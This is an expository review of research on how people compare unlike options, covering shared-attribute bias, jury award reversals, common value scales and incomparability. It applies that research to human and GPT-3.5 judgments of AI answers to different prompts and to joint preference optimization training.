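People who thought aloud mentioned less important shared attributes almost twice as often as more important unshared ones. But the difference in importance was modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings ranged from 2.7 to 3.6 for the less important attributes and from 3.75 to 4.4 for the more important ones. As in Johnson's experiments, the number of mentions doesn't measure how much an attribute affected people's choices.

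Lindemann and Markman's task resembles judging AI answers because participants read about the colleges in paragraphs, had to find the shared attributes themselves, and were choosing for someone else. Choosing for others may make people think more abstractly, as Cho and colleagues argued, but most participants in this study focused on the specific points that both descriptions covered.

Zhang and Markman (1998) applied the same theory to competition between brands. As Kivetz and Simonson summarize it, a new brand competes better with an established one by beating it on shared attributes than by offering unique features. By analogy, a writer who wanted to win cross-task comparisons would improve the qualities a judge can compare directly and neglect those that only make sense for one kind of answer. Training could push an AI system to do the same.

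### When people notice the rest

Some people pay more attention to attributes that only one option has. *The Difference Between Differences* (Nam, Wang and Lee, 2012) describes four studies of choices between competing brands. Experts sought out these attributes more than novices did and relied on them more than on shared ones. Novices used an unshared attribute more when the researchers increased either their motivation or their knowledge. Zhang and Markman (2001) also reported that people rely more on unshared attributes when they are more involved in a decision.

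The finding about motivation seems to conflict with Slovic and MacPhillamy's, since their rewards had no effect. This may be because effort helps only if there is something to work out. A novice who thinks harder about an unusual camera feature may realize what it is good for, but thinking harder about a score of 70 for need to achieve doesn't reveal much more than the number. An AI system's answers are more like the camera feature, because a judge who makes the effort can run the program or reread the letter.

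Kivetz and Simonson found that the tendency to follow the shared attribute also varies with how much people enjoy thinking. They measured this with a questionnaire and split 190 people at the median score. In one choice between computers, 75 percent of those who enjoyed thinking less followed the shared attribute, compared with 46 percent of those who enjoyed it more. For one pair of yogurts, the figures were 81 and 40 percent. Those who enjoyed thinking more still followed the shared attribute in some of the other pairs.

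Thinking about priorities beforehand also helped. When people first rated how important speed, memory and battery life were to them in general, the share who chose computer B over C fell from 64 to 43 percent. The results for yogurt were less clear. The share who chose according to the shared attribute in one pair fell from 70 to 50 percent, but the estimated frequency of cycles hardly changed. Still, this worked better than the warnings in the earlier experiments, perhaps because it gave people priorities to rely on when an attribute was missing. AI developers could similarly have judges decide what matters for each kind of answer before they see a pair. To compare a program with a letter, however, the judges would need two separate lists, and they would still have to decide how to weigh a working program against a tactful letter.

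These studies mostly concern products of the same kind, so a person can be an expert in both options. Someone comparing a program with a letter may be an expert in programs but not in letters. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that this judge would use the program's unshared attributes, but they don't show how the judge would evaluate the letter.

The extra weight can also outlast the choice that produced it. Kivetz and Simonson had 348 people choose between yogurts or computers three times, twice with information missing and then with full information. In the third choice, people tended to favor the option that was better on the attribute shared earlier. This shifted the share choosing an option by 26 percentage points for yogurt and 15 for computers. When another 200 people did about ten minutes of unrelated tasks before the third choice, the shifts were 23 and 12 points, although the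 12-point shift could have been chance. If this carries over to text, judges might give more weight to length when they return to comparing two answers to the same prompt after a series of cross-task comparisons. Developers who mix the two kinds of comparison in one session could then find the bias in both.

### Comparing side by side and judging alone

Even when both options have every attribute, the task can change how much weight people give each attribute. Attributes like price, which Nowlis and Simonson call "comparable", gain relative weight when people choose between options side by side. Attributes like brand name, which they call "enriched", gain relative weight when people rate each option separately.

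Unlike length, which is a comparable attribute, the tact of a condolence letter is an enriched one. A reader can tell whether a single letter would comfort or hurt its recipient, but would find it hard to say how much more tactful one letter is than another. Judging answers side by side could therefore reduce the weight people give to tact, even when both answers are letters.

Slovic and MacPhillamy's effect has a different trigger. Their judges always compared two students, but only some dimensions had scores for both. Cross-task comparison combines the two conditions, because the answers appear side by side and most of the attributes that would show their quality apply to only one of them. A judge might already give length too much weight when comparing two letters, and give it even more when comparing a letter with a program. Only this increase would support the hypothesis about cross-task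 data.

Rating each answer alone might reduce the problem but may not eliminate it. In tentative results, Kivetz and Simonson found that people still gave extra weight to shared attributes when they rated two options separately, although the effect may have been smaller. Both options were on the same page, so people could still have compared them.

### How this differs from abstraction

Abstraction and giving extra weight to shared attributes both help people choose between dissimilar options. In abstraction, the judge creates a new standard that applies to both options, such as necessity or how much an answer helped its user. When giving extra weight to a shared attribute, the judge relies too heavily on something already visible in both options, such as length. Only this second process lets length or fluency directly influence the choice.

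Abstract thinking may protect people from giving too much weight to what two options share, at least when the options are similar enough to have several attributes in common. *Shaping Consumer Preference Using Alignable Attributes* (Sun, Keh and Lee, 2019) compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. Across four studies, those focused on avoiding losses tended to think more concretely and relied more on shared attributes. Those focused on gains tended to think more abstractly, and unshared attributes influenced them more.

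If people judging AI answers use more abstract criteria as the answers become less alike, the weight they give to length could fall, stay the same or rise, depending on whether this shift is stronger than the tendency to give extra weight to features the answers share. In Johnson's results, price took up a fairly steady share of comparisons while the other criteria became more abstract, which is compatible with this.

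Gentner and Markman's word lists also suggest what people turn to when little matches. In their first experiment, function (what a thing is for) made up 42 percent of the differences that students listed for dissimilar pairs, and category (what kind of thing it is) made up 23 percent. The differences listed for similar pairs were more varied, and function made up only 17 percent. Physical size, perhaps the closest equivalent to the length of a text, made up 8 percent of the differences for similar pairs but less than 4 percent for dissimilar ones. For dissimilar pairs, then, the students turned to general criteria but not to this easily seen one. However, they were only naming differences and had no reason to decide which of two things was better.

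### From scores to long texts

Applying these findings to AI answers is an inference, because the experiments used test scores, lists of product attributes and short paragraphs about colleges. Participants never chose between long texts written for different purposes.

One difference is that the shared attributes in the experiments were relevant to the decision. English skills help predict college grades, and battery life is a good reason to buy a computer. The experiments show that people give too much weight to such attributes, not that they give weight to irrelevant ones. The effect can therefore only amplify a preference for length that judges already have, perhaps because a longer answer seems more complete or suggests more effort.

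An attribute that doesn't apply to an option also differs from one whose value is missing. A missing driving time leaves a health-club customer wondering whether the club is far away, and people used such doubts to support the option they already favored. Handling an empty file doesn't apply to a letter of condolence, so the judge has no unknown fact to worry about, and this use of doubt may not carry over. The judge must still compare unlike merits, and Slovic and MacPhillamy's explanation rests on the difficulty of doing that.

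Kivetz and Simonson note that people may treat an attribute as partly unshared if the information about it is vague, hard to obtain or given on different scales. Accuracy in AI answers can be partly unshared in this way. Two factual answers each have some degree of accuracy, but a judge who can check only one is in much the same position as if the other's accuracy score were missing. Length is then easier to compare, even though the answers also differ in accuracy.

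Length is also more likely than fluency to get this extra weight. A judge can see at once that one answer fills two screens and the other fills only half of one, even if one is code and the other is prose. Fluency is harder to compare, since a smooth sentence and a neatly written function have little in common. Fluency would matter most when both answers contain a good deal of ordinary prose, as when a program with a long explanation is compared with a letter, or a summary with a travel plan.

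## Comparing harms and public causes of different kinds

A standard broad enough to judge two unlike options can be better than the narrower standards it replaces. Someone asked only about coral reefs may never consider whether human illness matters more, but comparing the two directly can raise that question. Psychologists have studied such comparisons by asking people how much they would give to public causes and how severely they would punish companies.

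### Coral reefs and bone marrow cancer

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) asked people about damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing in Asia and about a rise in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, among the elderly. The researchers expected people to see the reef damage as a significant ecological problem and the myeloma as a fairly minor health problem. They also expected people to give public health a higher priority than ecology, but only when comparing the two directly.

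Each participant judged one problem alone, then saw the other and judged it with both in mind. The participants were 100 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who gave ratings from 0 to 6, and 391 residents of Austin, Texas. Of the Austin residents, 130 gave ratings and 261 said how much they would pay towards a solution.

| | Reefs alone | Reefs after myeloma | Myeloma alone | Myeloma after reefs |
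|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, museum visitors | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction from contributing, museum visitors | 3.54 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction from contributing, Austin residents | 3.47 | 3.05 | 2.98 | 3.76 |
| Payment, Austin residents | $45 | $59 | $69 | $109 |

In all three sets of ratings, the reefs scored higher when people judged each problem alone, and myeloma scored higher when they had both in mind. People offered more money for myeloma both times, but its lead grew from $24 to $50 when they compared the two. People always made the comparison second, so answering the first set of questions may have affected their later answers. However, that alone would not explain why ratings rose for myeloma and fell for the reefs.

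Kahneman and Ritov had earlier tested seven pairs, each made up of an ecological problem and a public health problem. One group considered 12 to 14 problems independently and said how much they would pay to address each. Among those who gave different amounts for the two problems in a pair, an average of 41 percent offered more for the health problem. Another group had to choose which of the two projects to keep when the budget could not cover both, and 66 percent of their choices favored health. The two methods gave similar results for five other pairs in which both problems were of the same kind. The reversal therefore seems to come from comparing different kinds of problem, not just from choosing instead of naming a price.

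### Punishing companies for injury and fraud

The same thing happens with punitive damages, the money a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment on top of compensation. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 114 people eligible for jury service set damages in one or both of two cases. In one case, a company's faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury. In the other, a company had committed business fraud. Among people who judged only one case, the median award was $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among those who judged both, the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury, and 75 percent punished the injury more heavily.

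The two cases also differed in the compensation already awarded, which was $10 million for the fraud and $500,000 for the injury. People asked to name an amount tend to choose one closer to any figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. The $10 million figure may have raised the fraud awards, and comparing the two cases may have weakened that effect.

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, removed this difference by setting compensation at $500,000 in every case. The defendant was always a company with annual profits of about $150 million. They showed each of 1,035 Texans eligible for jury service one of three pairs of legal cases. In one pair, one case involved a surgeon who had ignored safety rules and injured a patient, and the other involved a distributor that had broken a contract and damaged a supplier's business. Participants first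 judged one case alone, then read the other, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it on the same scale.

When people compared a physical injury with a financial case instead of judging it alone, the median award for the injury, averaged over the three cases, rose from $1 million to $2.25 million. It rose in all three injury cases, while the awards for financial harm did not change significantly. Participants also judged pairs of public causes, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers and protecting dolphin breeding sites. Again, comparison raised ratings and payments for the human cause and had little effect on the environmental one.

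In the smaller study, most of the reversal came from a 90 percent drop in the fraud award, perhaps because the $10 million anchor had inflated it. In the larger study, the injury award rose instead. In both, comparing the cases raised the award for physical injury relative to the award for fraud.

### Measuring a case against others of its kind

Sunstein and colleagues explain the change by asking whether an eagle is large and whether a cabin is small. Most people would say yes to both, even though a cabin is much bigger than an eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. The same thing happens with outrage. A dinner guest who insults the hostess can cause more anger than an official whose misconduct does far more harm, because people judge the guest by the standards of dinner parties.

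Suppose a juror would rate the child's injury 8 and the fraud 5 on a single scale of seriousness, where a typical injury case is a 7 and a typical fraud is a 3. When judging each case alone, the juror compares it with typical cases of its kind. The injury is 1 point worse than typical and the fraud is 2 points worse, so the juror punishes the fraud more. When judging the two cases together, the juror compares 8 with 5 and punishes the injury more.

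The ratings could have changed only because the word "severe" can mean one thing for injuries and another for frauds. But a dollar is worth the same for both, so the change in awards suggests that the comparison altered the judgment itself.

The typical level for each kind of case works much like the prompt constant. When people judge a case alone, they in effect subtract this level, which removes the information about how one kind compares with another. People who rate AI answers one at a time may do the same, judging a letter of condolence against other letters and a program against other programs. This could be one reason Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that human helpfulness ratings barely varied between prompts, although the answers may also have been about equally good. Ratings of single answers may therefore be a poor way to put different tasks on a common scale.

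Another weakness of separate judgments is that people use scales differently. Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which 899 people judged 28 cases of injury from faulty products. Among those who set damages in dollars, differences between the cases explained only 6 percent of the variation in awards. When the researchers replaced each person's awards with that person's ranking of the cases, the figure rose to 51 percent. People agreed fairly well about which cases were worse, but one person might express strong disapproval with $100,000 and another with $1 million. Choosing between two options avoids this problem because it doesn't require a number.

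But all 28 cases were of the same kind. Sunstein and colleagues expect less agreement when people compare cases of different kinds, partly because some questions, such as how many animals died, apply to only one of the cases. If they are right, comparisons of AI answers to different tasks would be noisier than comparisons of answers to the same prompt.

### Whether the wider view is better

The case for comparing different kinds of harm is that people would reject some of their separate judgments if they saw them together. A juror who punishes the fraud more heavily when judging each case alone, then reverses the order after seeing both, evidently left something out. Kahneman and colleagues argue that judgments based on more considerations and a broader context are more likely to be stable and rational. In these studies, the broader consideration was the importance of human safety, which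 is generic and abstract, but few people would call it shallow.

But a single comparison adds only one other case, and the result can depend on which case that is. Sunstein and colleagues advise against showing juries cases from other categories, because any small selection would be arbitrary and someone could pick cases to push the award up or down. Kahneman and colleagues likewise say the context has to be broad and impartially chosen. They cite a 1993 study by Kemp and Maxwell, in which people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when it was the only cause they considered. When people instead set an amount for environmental protection in general and divided it among narrower causes, they gave $0.29 to the same protection.

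Side-by-side judgment may also give too much weight to the kind of harm and too little to its severity. Sunstein and colleagues accept that a trivial injury matters less than a huge financial loss. But in the reef experiment, Kahneman and colleagues chose a health problem they thought people would consider minor, and participants still put it first when they compared the two. Participants may have concluded that even a minor threat to human health outweighs the damage to the reefs, or they may have applied a rule that people come first. Researchers would have to vary the severity of each problem to distinguish these explanations.

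A rule like this would help little in training an AI system. Suppose judges prefer any answer to a medical question over any joke, because health matters more than entertainment. The reward model can fit these choices by giving medical questions a higher prompt constant, which doesn't change how the system answers them. But if developers filter a mixed pool of answers by score, they may discard excellent jokes and keep mediocre medical advice.

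Developers who care about the quality of answers might therefore want judges to keep part of the narrow view. A judge who considers how well each answer did its own job compares the letter with good letters and the program with good programs. Researchers who study juries see this habit as a source of injustice, because the law should treat worse harms more severely. But an AI system has to write both letters and programs well, regardless of which matters more.

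### Quantities that are hard to judge alone

A comparison can also change which attributes people notice. Kahneman and colleagues draw on Hsee (1996), who explained some reversals by evaluability, which is how easy an attribute is to judge. An attribute with low evaluability means little to people until they have something to compare it with, so it has little effect on separate judgments and more on side-by-side ones.

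A 1992 study by Desvousges and colleagues shows how little effect such an attribute can have when people see only one value of it. They told three groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drowned in uncovered oil ponds each year, and asked people how much they would pay for nets to prevent this. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundred times as many birds raised the payment by only 10 percent. Most people can't tell whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot, and Kahneman and colleagues suggest that they respond to an image of a single bird soaked in oil.

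Quantities do affect people's judgments when the same person sees several of them, but people don't always combine them sensibly with other information. Kahneman and Ritov described population declines of various sizes in more and less popular species. A larger decline raised people's ratings and contributions by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied the number of animals at stake by how much they valued each one, a larger decline should have mattered more for the popular species. Instead, they seem to have treated the size of the decline as a separate reason to support the cause.

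The length of an AI answer could have a similar effect. Suppose a judge reads two travel plans separately and gives an accurate 500-word plan an 8 and a less accurate 1,000-word plan a 7. Side by side, the difference in length is obvious, and if the judge gives the longer plan 2 extra points for seeming thorough, it wins 9 to 8. Comparison would improve people's judgments about the birds because the number of deaths matters, but it makes the judgment about the travel plans worse unless the extra 500 words are useful.

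Comparing texts from different tasks adds a further problem, because people may normally judge length by what is usual for the kind of text. A reader might find 400 words long for a letter of condolence and 900 words ordinary for a program with an explanation. If the reader compares the two directly without allowing for this, the program will look more thorough only because it is longer. The change in perspective that makes people consider human safety could therefore also make them consider raw length. This is only an inference, since these experiments did not involve judging the quality of texts.

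### Whether people have a common scale

If people had a single scale of value, they could use it to compare a program with a letter. Kahneman and colleagues conclude from the reversals that people have no complete and coherent order of likes and dislikes. Walasek and Brown go further and argue that no universal scale of value exists. Many neuroscientists disagree, because the same parts of the brain respond to the value of very different things.

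A 2024 review, *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, describes an experiment in which Chib and colleagues scanned people's brains as they made choices. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked both how much people would pay for snacks and trinkets and the value of money. Other studies, including Levy and Glimcher (2011), have linked activity in this region to the rate at which people trade one kind of reward for another, such as food for money. In *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018), people either saw or heard a description of a lottery. A computer program trained to recognize value from brain activity in the visual trials could also recognize it in the spoken ones.

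Sripada (2026) argues in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that people could hardly manage without a common scale. They constantly trade off food, money, safety and leisure, and a single scale is an efficient way to store and adjust these trade-offs. If a food stops being nourishing, for example, the brain can lower that food's value instead of revising its exchange rate with every alternative.

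Walasek and Brown reply that simple rules could explain the brain evidence, drawing on work by Piantadosi and Hayden. One such rule is to choose only by the shared attribute that varies most between the options. Its predictions can be hard to distinguish from those of a model that adds up the value of each option. This matters for AI training because length may well be the attribute that varies most between an 80-word letter and a 900-word program. A judge who followed the rule would then choose by length, but the choices might look as if the judge had weighed everything on one scale.

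Walasek and Brown describe two basic ways to choose when several incommensurable values matter. People can pick one value and ignore the others, or count how many values favor each option. Counting could give shallow proxies more influence because there are many of them. If a program is longer, better formatted and more detailed than a letter, but the letter is more tactful, counting favors the program three to one, however important tact is.

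Sripada also argues that a common scale can shape people's choices even if they don't use it when they choose. People may learn a rule from the rewards that follow their actions, then apply it without working out the value of each option. This might produce sensible choices between familiar things like food and leisure. But people who judge AI answers have probably never had feedback on how to weigh a program against a condolence letter, so they may have no learned rule that fits.

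The brain studies make a common scale plausible for rewards that people want for themselves, but they don't establish that people have one for the quality of texts written for somebody else. Even if such a scale exists, the jury experiments show that people may not apply it when they judge a case without comparing it to others.

### Better in what respect?

People can make sensible comparisons without a common unit of value. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls two things incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable only if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison holds between them. A new car and a donation to Oxfam may share no unit of value, but the donation can still be morally better. Likewise, a judge may be able to say that a program served its user better than a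 letter did, but not how much better.

The Bradley–Terry model calculates how far apart two answers are from how consistently people choose one over the other, which need not match how much better they think it is. If 95 percent of judges prefer the program to the letter, the program will score about 3 points higher, even if they all think it is only slightly better.

According to Chang, a comparison also has to be made in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, but "cheese is better than chalk" is an incomplete thought. The respect is called the covering consideration, or covering value in Walasek and Brown, and it has to apply to both things. The number four and beauty can't be compared for tastiness, nor can a letter and a program for how well they handle an empty file. Chang calls such things noncomparable in that respect.

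The question "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify a covering value, the value by which the answers are to be compared. When a judge compares two corrections of the same program, the user's request supplies that value, because the user wants a program that works. When the judge compares a program with a letter, the two requests supply different values, so the judge has to find a third that covers both.

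Chang thinks noncomparability matters little in practice, because what matters in a real choice always applies to both options. Someone who can spend an annual bonus on either a car or a donation has a reason to compare them. But nobody has to give up the program to get the letter, so a judge comparing them has no practical purpose for deciding what matters, and the developers have to state one in their instructions. Walasek and Brown expect that many effects of context would disappear if experimenters told people which value to use, such as battery life when choosing a phone, but this is a thought experiment that still needs testing.

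Chang also argues that two things may be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. If a letter and a program were exactly equal in value, fixing one awkward sentence would make the letter better than the program. If they are on a par, the improved letter may still be neither better nor worse. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent parity. It can give the letter and the program the same score, but any increase in the letter's score then makes the letter more likely to be preferred.

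### Letting judges decline to choose

Some researchers have therefore proposed that AI training should stop assuming that people can rank every pair of options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues discuss replacing the single score with several scores or with a range. If a program's value lies between 1 and 3 and a letter's between 2 and 4, the ranges overlap and the model doesn't have to rank the program against the letter. They think learning a single reward suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. McCay suggests in a 2025 article that AI systems should recognize when the options they face are incommensurable, and that developers should test how well the systems handle such choices.

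*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model that lets people abstain. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B always add up to 1. In the new model, they can add up to less, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. Abstaining is different from declaring a tie, which means judging the answers equally good.

Suppose 50 percent of judges choose the program, 30 percent choose the letter and 20 percent decline. If developers drop the judges who declined, the program has 62.5 percent of the remaining votes, and the Bradley–Terry model puts its score about 0.5 above the letter's. The scores would be the same if nobody had declined and 62.5 percent had chosen the program, so they don't show that a fifth of the judges could not or would not compare the answers.

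Zhou and colleagues need rules to keep choices and abstentions consistent. One rule is that people who prefer each of two options to a third should also be willing to choose between those two. For example, if people looking for something to do indoors in Seoul prefer a zoo to a library and a maze to a library, they should be willing to choose between the zoo and the maze. The rule applies to answers to a single prompt, and it would be less convincing across different tasks. Almost anyone would prefer either a working program or a kind letter to a page of gibberish, but they might still refuse to choose between the program and the letter.

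Another rule is that whenever people prefer one option to another, a chain of comparisons connects the two, with no abstentions along the way. Zhou and colleagues imagine a poll on two very different conference speakers. People might hesitate to compare them directly but be willing to compare each with similar speakers in between. Developers could try something similar with AI answers by comparing the program with a technical explanation, the explanation with an email apologizing for a fault, and the email with the letter. Each step would be easier to judge, but a small preference for length at every step could still add up to a large one.

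The main result of *DPO Unchained* is that developers can combine a wide range of training formulas with any model of human choice in this family, including models that allow abstention. This gives developers a mathematical basis for training on comparisons that some people declined to judge. The result does not establish when people would abstain.

Letting judges abstain could reduce arbitrary choices if they did so whenever they had no good standard. But a judge who can easily choose by length has no reason to abstain. In Kivetz and Simonson's study, people who followed a shared attribute tended to find the choice easy. If the same is true of judges, those who abstain may be the ones who were trying to weigh tact against working code, and the remaining choices would depend even more on length.

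## Judging answers to different instructions: the joint preference study

Studies of household goods, public causes and court cases give only indirect evidence about how people compare AI answers. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) had people compare an AI answer to one instruction with an AI answer to another, and trained an AI system on such comparisons. Their 2025 revision, published under the same title, makes one important change to the figures.

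### How the study worked

The answers came from two public datasets. TL;DR contains posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with two short summaries. Anthropic-Helpful contains open-ended questions to an AI assistant, such as how to attract more hummingbirds to a yard, each with two answers.

In the same-prompt comparisons, judges chose between the two answers to one instruction. Bansal and colleagues call the cross-prompt comparisons joint preferences. To create them, they picked one of the two answers at random and paired it with an answer to a different instruction from the same dataset. Judges saw both instructions and both answers, and could call the answers equal.

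Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, made 2,000 of the comparisons for $720 in total. Most lived in the United States or Canada, and two workers judged each pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time, made about 50,000 more for $100. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

People were told to decide whether one response answered its own instruction better than the other answered its own. In Chang's terms, this gave them a covering value for comparing unlike answers. They also had to consider whether each response was helpful, natural in its language and accurate. GPT-3.5 was asked only which response was better, though its prompt also listed accuracy, coherence (including correct grammar) and harmlessness.

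Judges got the same lists of criteria for the same-prompt comparisons. All these criteria are generic, so the study can't show whether people turn to generic criteria on their own when answers are dissimilar. The instructions may also have kept judges from changing their criteria as they otherwise would.

### The dog and the chili recipe

One user asked why a dog with no fleas was scratching so much. Response A named fleas as the most likely cause, said there were many others, and recommended a vet. Response B suggested dry skin and a bath. The annotator preferred A because it gave possible causes and recommended a vet.

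Another user asked for a good chili recipe. Response C said it was no expert but asked what kind of chili the user wanted. Response D said it had no cooking experience, then said it had been programmed to answer questions about cooking. The annotator preferred C because its question was reasonable and D made little sense.

B and D had both lost, but the annotator still clearly preferred B when comparing them across prompts, because B answered the question about the dog while D did not give an accurate answer about chili. Bansal and colleagues point out that the annotators' earlier explanations had not emphasized accuracy.

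This change in stated reasons doesn't require a change in criteria. A and B both tried to explain the scratching, so the annotator had no reason to mention that either answered the question. B and D differ in whether they answer it. A judge who always cares most about getting an answer would give these same explanations. Length did not decide this case, since B has 19 words and D has 28.

Another example is harder to interpret. A Reddit user complained that their fiancé never gave them presents. The annotator preferred a 22-word summary to a 40-word one because it was direct and easier to read, although the shorter summary's wording suggests that the fiancé was the one who got no presents. The annotator then compared the 40-word summary with a 17-word summary of a post by an atheist attracted to a devout Christian. The 17-word summary had been preferred to another summary of the same post,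 but the annotator chose the 40-word one because it gave a fuller picture of the poster's feelings.

The annotator may have cared about those feelings, or may have been impressed by a summary more than twice as long. We can't tell which from the stated reason, because a longer summary has more room to describe feelings.

Ease of reading, which is close to fluency, came up in cross-prompt explanations too. One annotator preferred advice about children's naps to a nonsensical reply about where ice cream was invented, and described the advice as correct, good and easy to read. However, Bansal and colleagues collected explanations for only a few decisions and used them as illustrations. They did not code and count the reasons, as Johnson did with the spoken comparisons, so the explanations can't establish whether any criterion became more common.

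### How often the choices changed

In some cross-prompt comparisons, both answers had won their same-prompt comparisons or both had lost. Judges, counting both people and GPT-3.5, made a decisive choice in 71 percent of these. People did so 73.8 percent of the time for summaries and 77.9 percent for answers to questions, compared with 63.7 and 68.5 percent for GPT-3.5. People can evidently make such comparisons, but they could be using either a good standard or one that is just easy to apply.

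In other comparisons, an earlier winner met an earlier loser. Bansal and colleagues give these results:

| | Preferred the earlier winner | Preferred the earlier loser | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, people | 41.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| Questions, people | 57.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Average | 52.0% | 19.0% | 29.0% |

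On average, judges did not prefer the earlier winner in about 48 percent of comparisons, but most of these were ties. They reversed the expected order in 19 percent. The average weights people and GPT-3.5 equally, although this analysis used about 1,000 human annotations and 48,000 from GPT-3.5.

Even the ties are ambiguous. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement, they combined two people's judgments into one verdict. Opposite choices counted as a tie, but if only one person called the answers equal, the other person's choice became the verdict. If they used the same rule here, some of the human ties came from two people who chose different answers. GPT-3.5's ties were cases in which its choice depended on the order of the answers.

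For summaries, agreement between the two annotators was 69 percent on same-prompt comparisons and 62 percent on cross-prompt comparisons. For answers to questions, it was 70.1 and 68.8 percent. If only one annotator called the two responses equal, that counted as half an agreement. Under this rule, random guessing would give slightly more than 50 percent agreement, so 62 percent is not much better than guessing.

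The text of the 2025 version gives the average agreement for cross-prompt comparisons as 68 percent, but the figures for the two datasets, 62 and 68.8, average 65.4. The 68 is probably left over from the 2024 version, in which Bansal and colleagues reported 74.8 percent agreement for questions instead of 68.8. In the older figures, people agreed more about answers to different questions than about answers to the same question, but after the correction they agreed less about cross-prompt comparisons than same-prompt ones in both datasets.

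The drop was larger for summaries (7 points) than for questions (1.3 points). That is surprising if comparing different kinds of tasks causes disagreement, because summarizing posts is always the same kind of task. One possible reason is that judges had to read two Reddit posts to compare summaries of different posts, and some may have skimmed them.

### Why a losing answer can beat a winning one

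Bansal and colleagues conclude from the 48 percent that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. But an answer that beats a weak rival may still be poor. Suppose a judge rates every answer by one fixed standard, giving the two answers about the dog 8 and 7 points and the two about chili 4 and 3. The 7-point answer loses its same-prompt comparison and the 4-point answer wins. If the judge then compares these two, the earlier loser beats the earlier winner, even though the judge's standard hasn't changed.

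Suppose a judge with a fixed standard ranks two answers to each of two prompts, and is equally likely to put the four in any order. The losing answer to the dog prompt beats the winning answer to the chili prompt only if both dog answers rank above both chili answers. The two dog answers can occupy six pairs of places in the ranking, and only one of these is the top two. The reversal therefore happens one time in six, or about 17 percent, even if the judge never makes a mistake or changes criteria.

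This calculation allows no ties, and when ties are excluded, reversals make up 27 percent of the decisions in the study. But mistakes raise the expected rate, and judges who agree only 62 to 70 percent of the time must make many. Differences between prompts raise it too. If the two answers to a prompt are always close in quality but some prompts get much better answers than others, an earlier win is almost no evidence of an answer's quality, and the rate approaches 50 percent. Judges applying a fixed standard could therefore easily produce the reversals. Criterion shifts may have contributed, but to detect them researchers would have to vary what an answer is compared with while controlling for its quality.

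### Training on cross-prompt judgments

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains an AI system on choices without building a separate reward model. It derives a score from the system's own probabilities. If I is an instruction and R a response, the score is

β × log[p(R given I) / p₀(R given I)]

where p is the probability under the system in training, p₀ is the probability under the system before this training, and β is a constant that Bansal and colleagues set to 0.1 in their main experiments. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

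Suppose training makes response B about 148 times as probable as before and response D about 1/148 as probable. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so B scores 0.5 and D scores −0.5. The difference of 1 gives B a 0.73 chance of being preferred.

Bansal and colleagues adapted this for cross-prompt comparisons in a method they call joint preference optimization, or JPO. It uses the probability of the instruction and the response together, which adds a second term to the score:

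β × log[p(I) / p₀(I)]

The added term depends only on the instruction, so it is a prompt constant. It cancels when both answers share a prompt, which reduces JPO to DPO, but not when the prompts differ. If training also makes the question about the dog 7.4 times as probable, every answer to it gains 0.2 points, and B's chance against D rises to 0.77.

This gives the system two ways to fit a judge's preference for B over D. It can make answers like B more probable, or it can make the user's question about the dog more probable, which need not change how it answers. If judges prefer one kind of question, the added term can account for much of that preference. The term can't fully account for a preference for length, because it is the same for long and short answers to the same question.

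Bansal and colleagues tested JPO on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. They first trained it on good answers, then on preferences. For 500 new instructions from each dataset, GPT-3.5 compared the model's answers with the answers that people had preferred in the original data. The figures are averages over three training runs and three settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

| Share of comparisons won against the reference answer | Summaries | Questions |
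|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO therefore beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 points on questions. The same method's score varied by up to 6.6 points between runs, but JPO scored higher than DPO in each of the three runs on both datasets. KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries, so much of JPO's advantage over DPO there may not come from comparing answers to different instructions.

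JPO also had about twice as much data as DPO, because it learned from both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons. To check whether this explained the gain, Bansal and colleagues trained it on an equal mix of the two, keeping the total the same as DPO's. It still beat DPO on summaries by 4.2 points. With cross-prompt comparisons alone, it won 71.7 percent of the time on summaries, but they report only 69 percent on questions, below DPO's 71.7. Cross-prompt data alone therefore seem to work less well on the questions dataset, which has more varied instructions.

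A more serious limitation is that GPT-3.5 both supplied the training preferences and judged these results. The human comparisons played no part in the training. If GPT-3.5 preferred longer answers, a system that learned to write longer answers would win more comparisons. The gains mean that JPO moved the system closer to GPT-3.5's preferences, but not necessarily to what people would call good.

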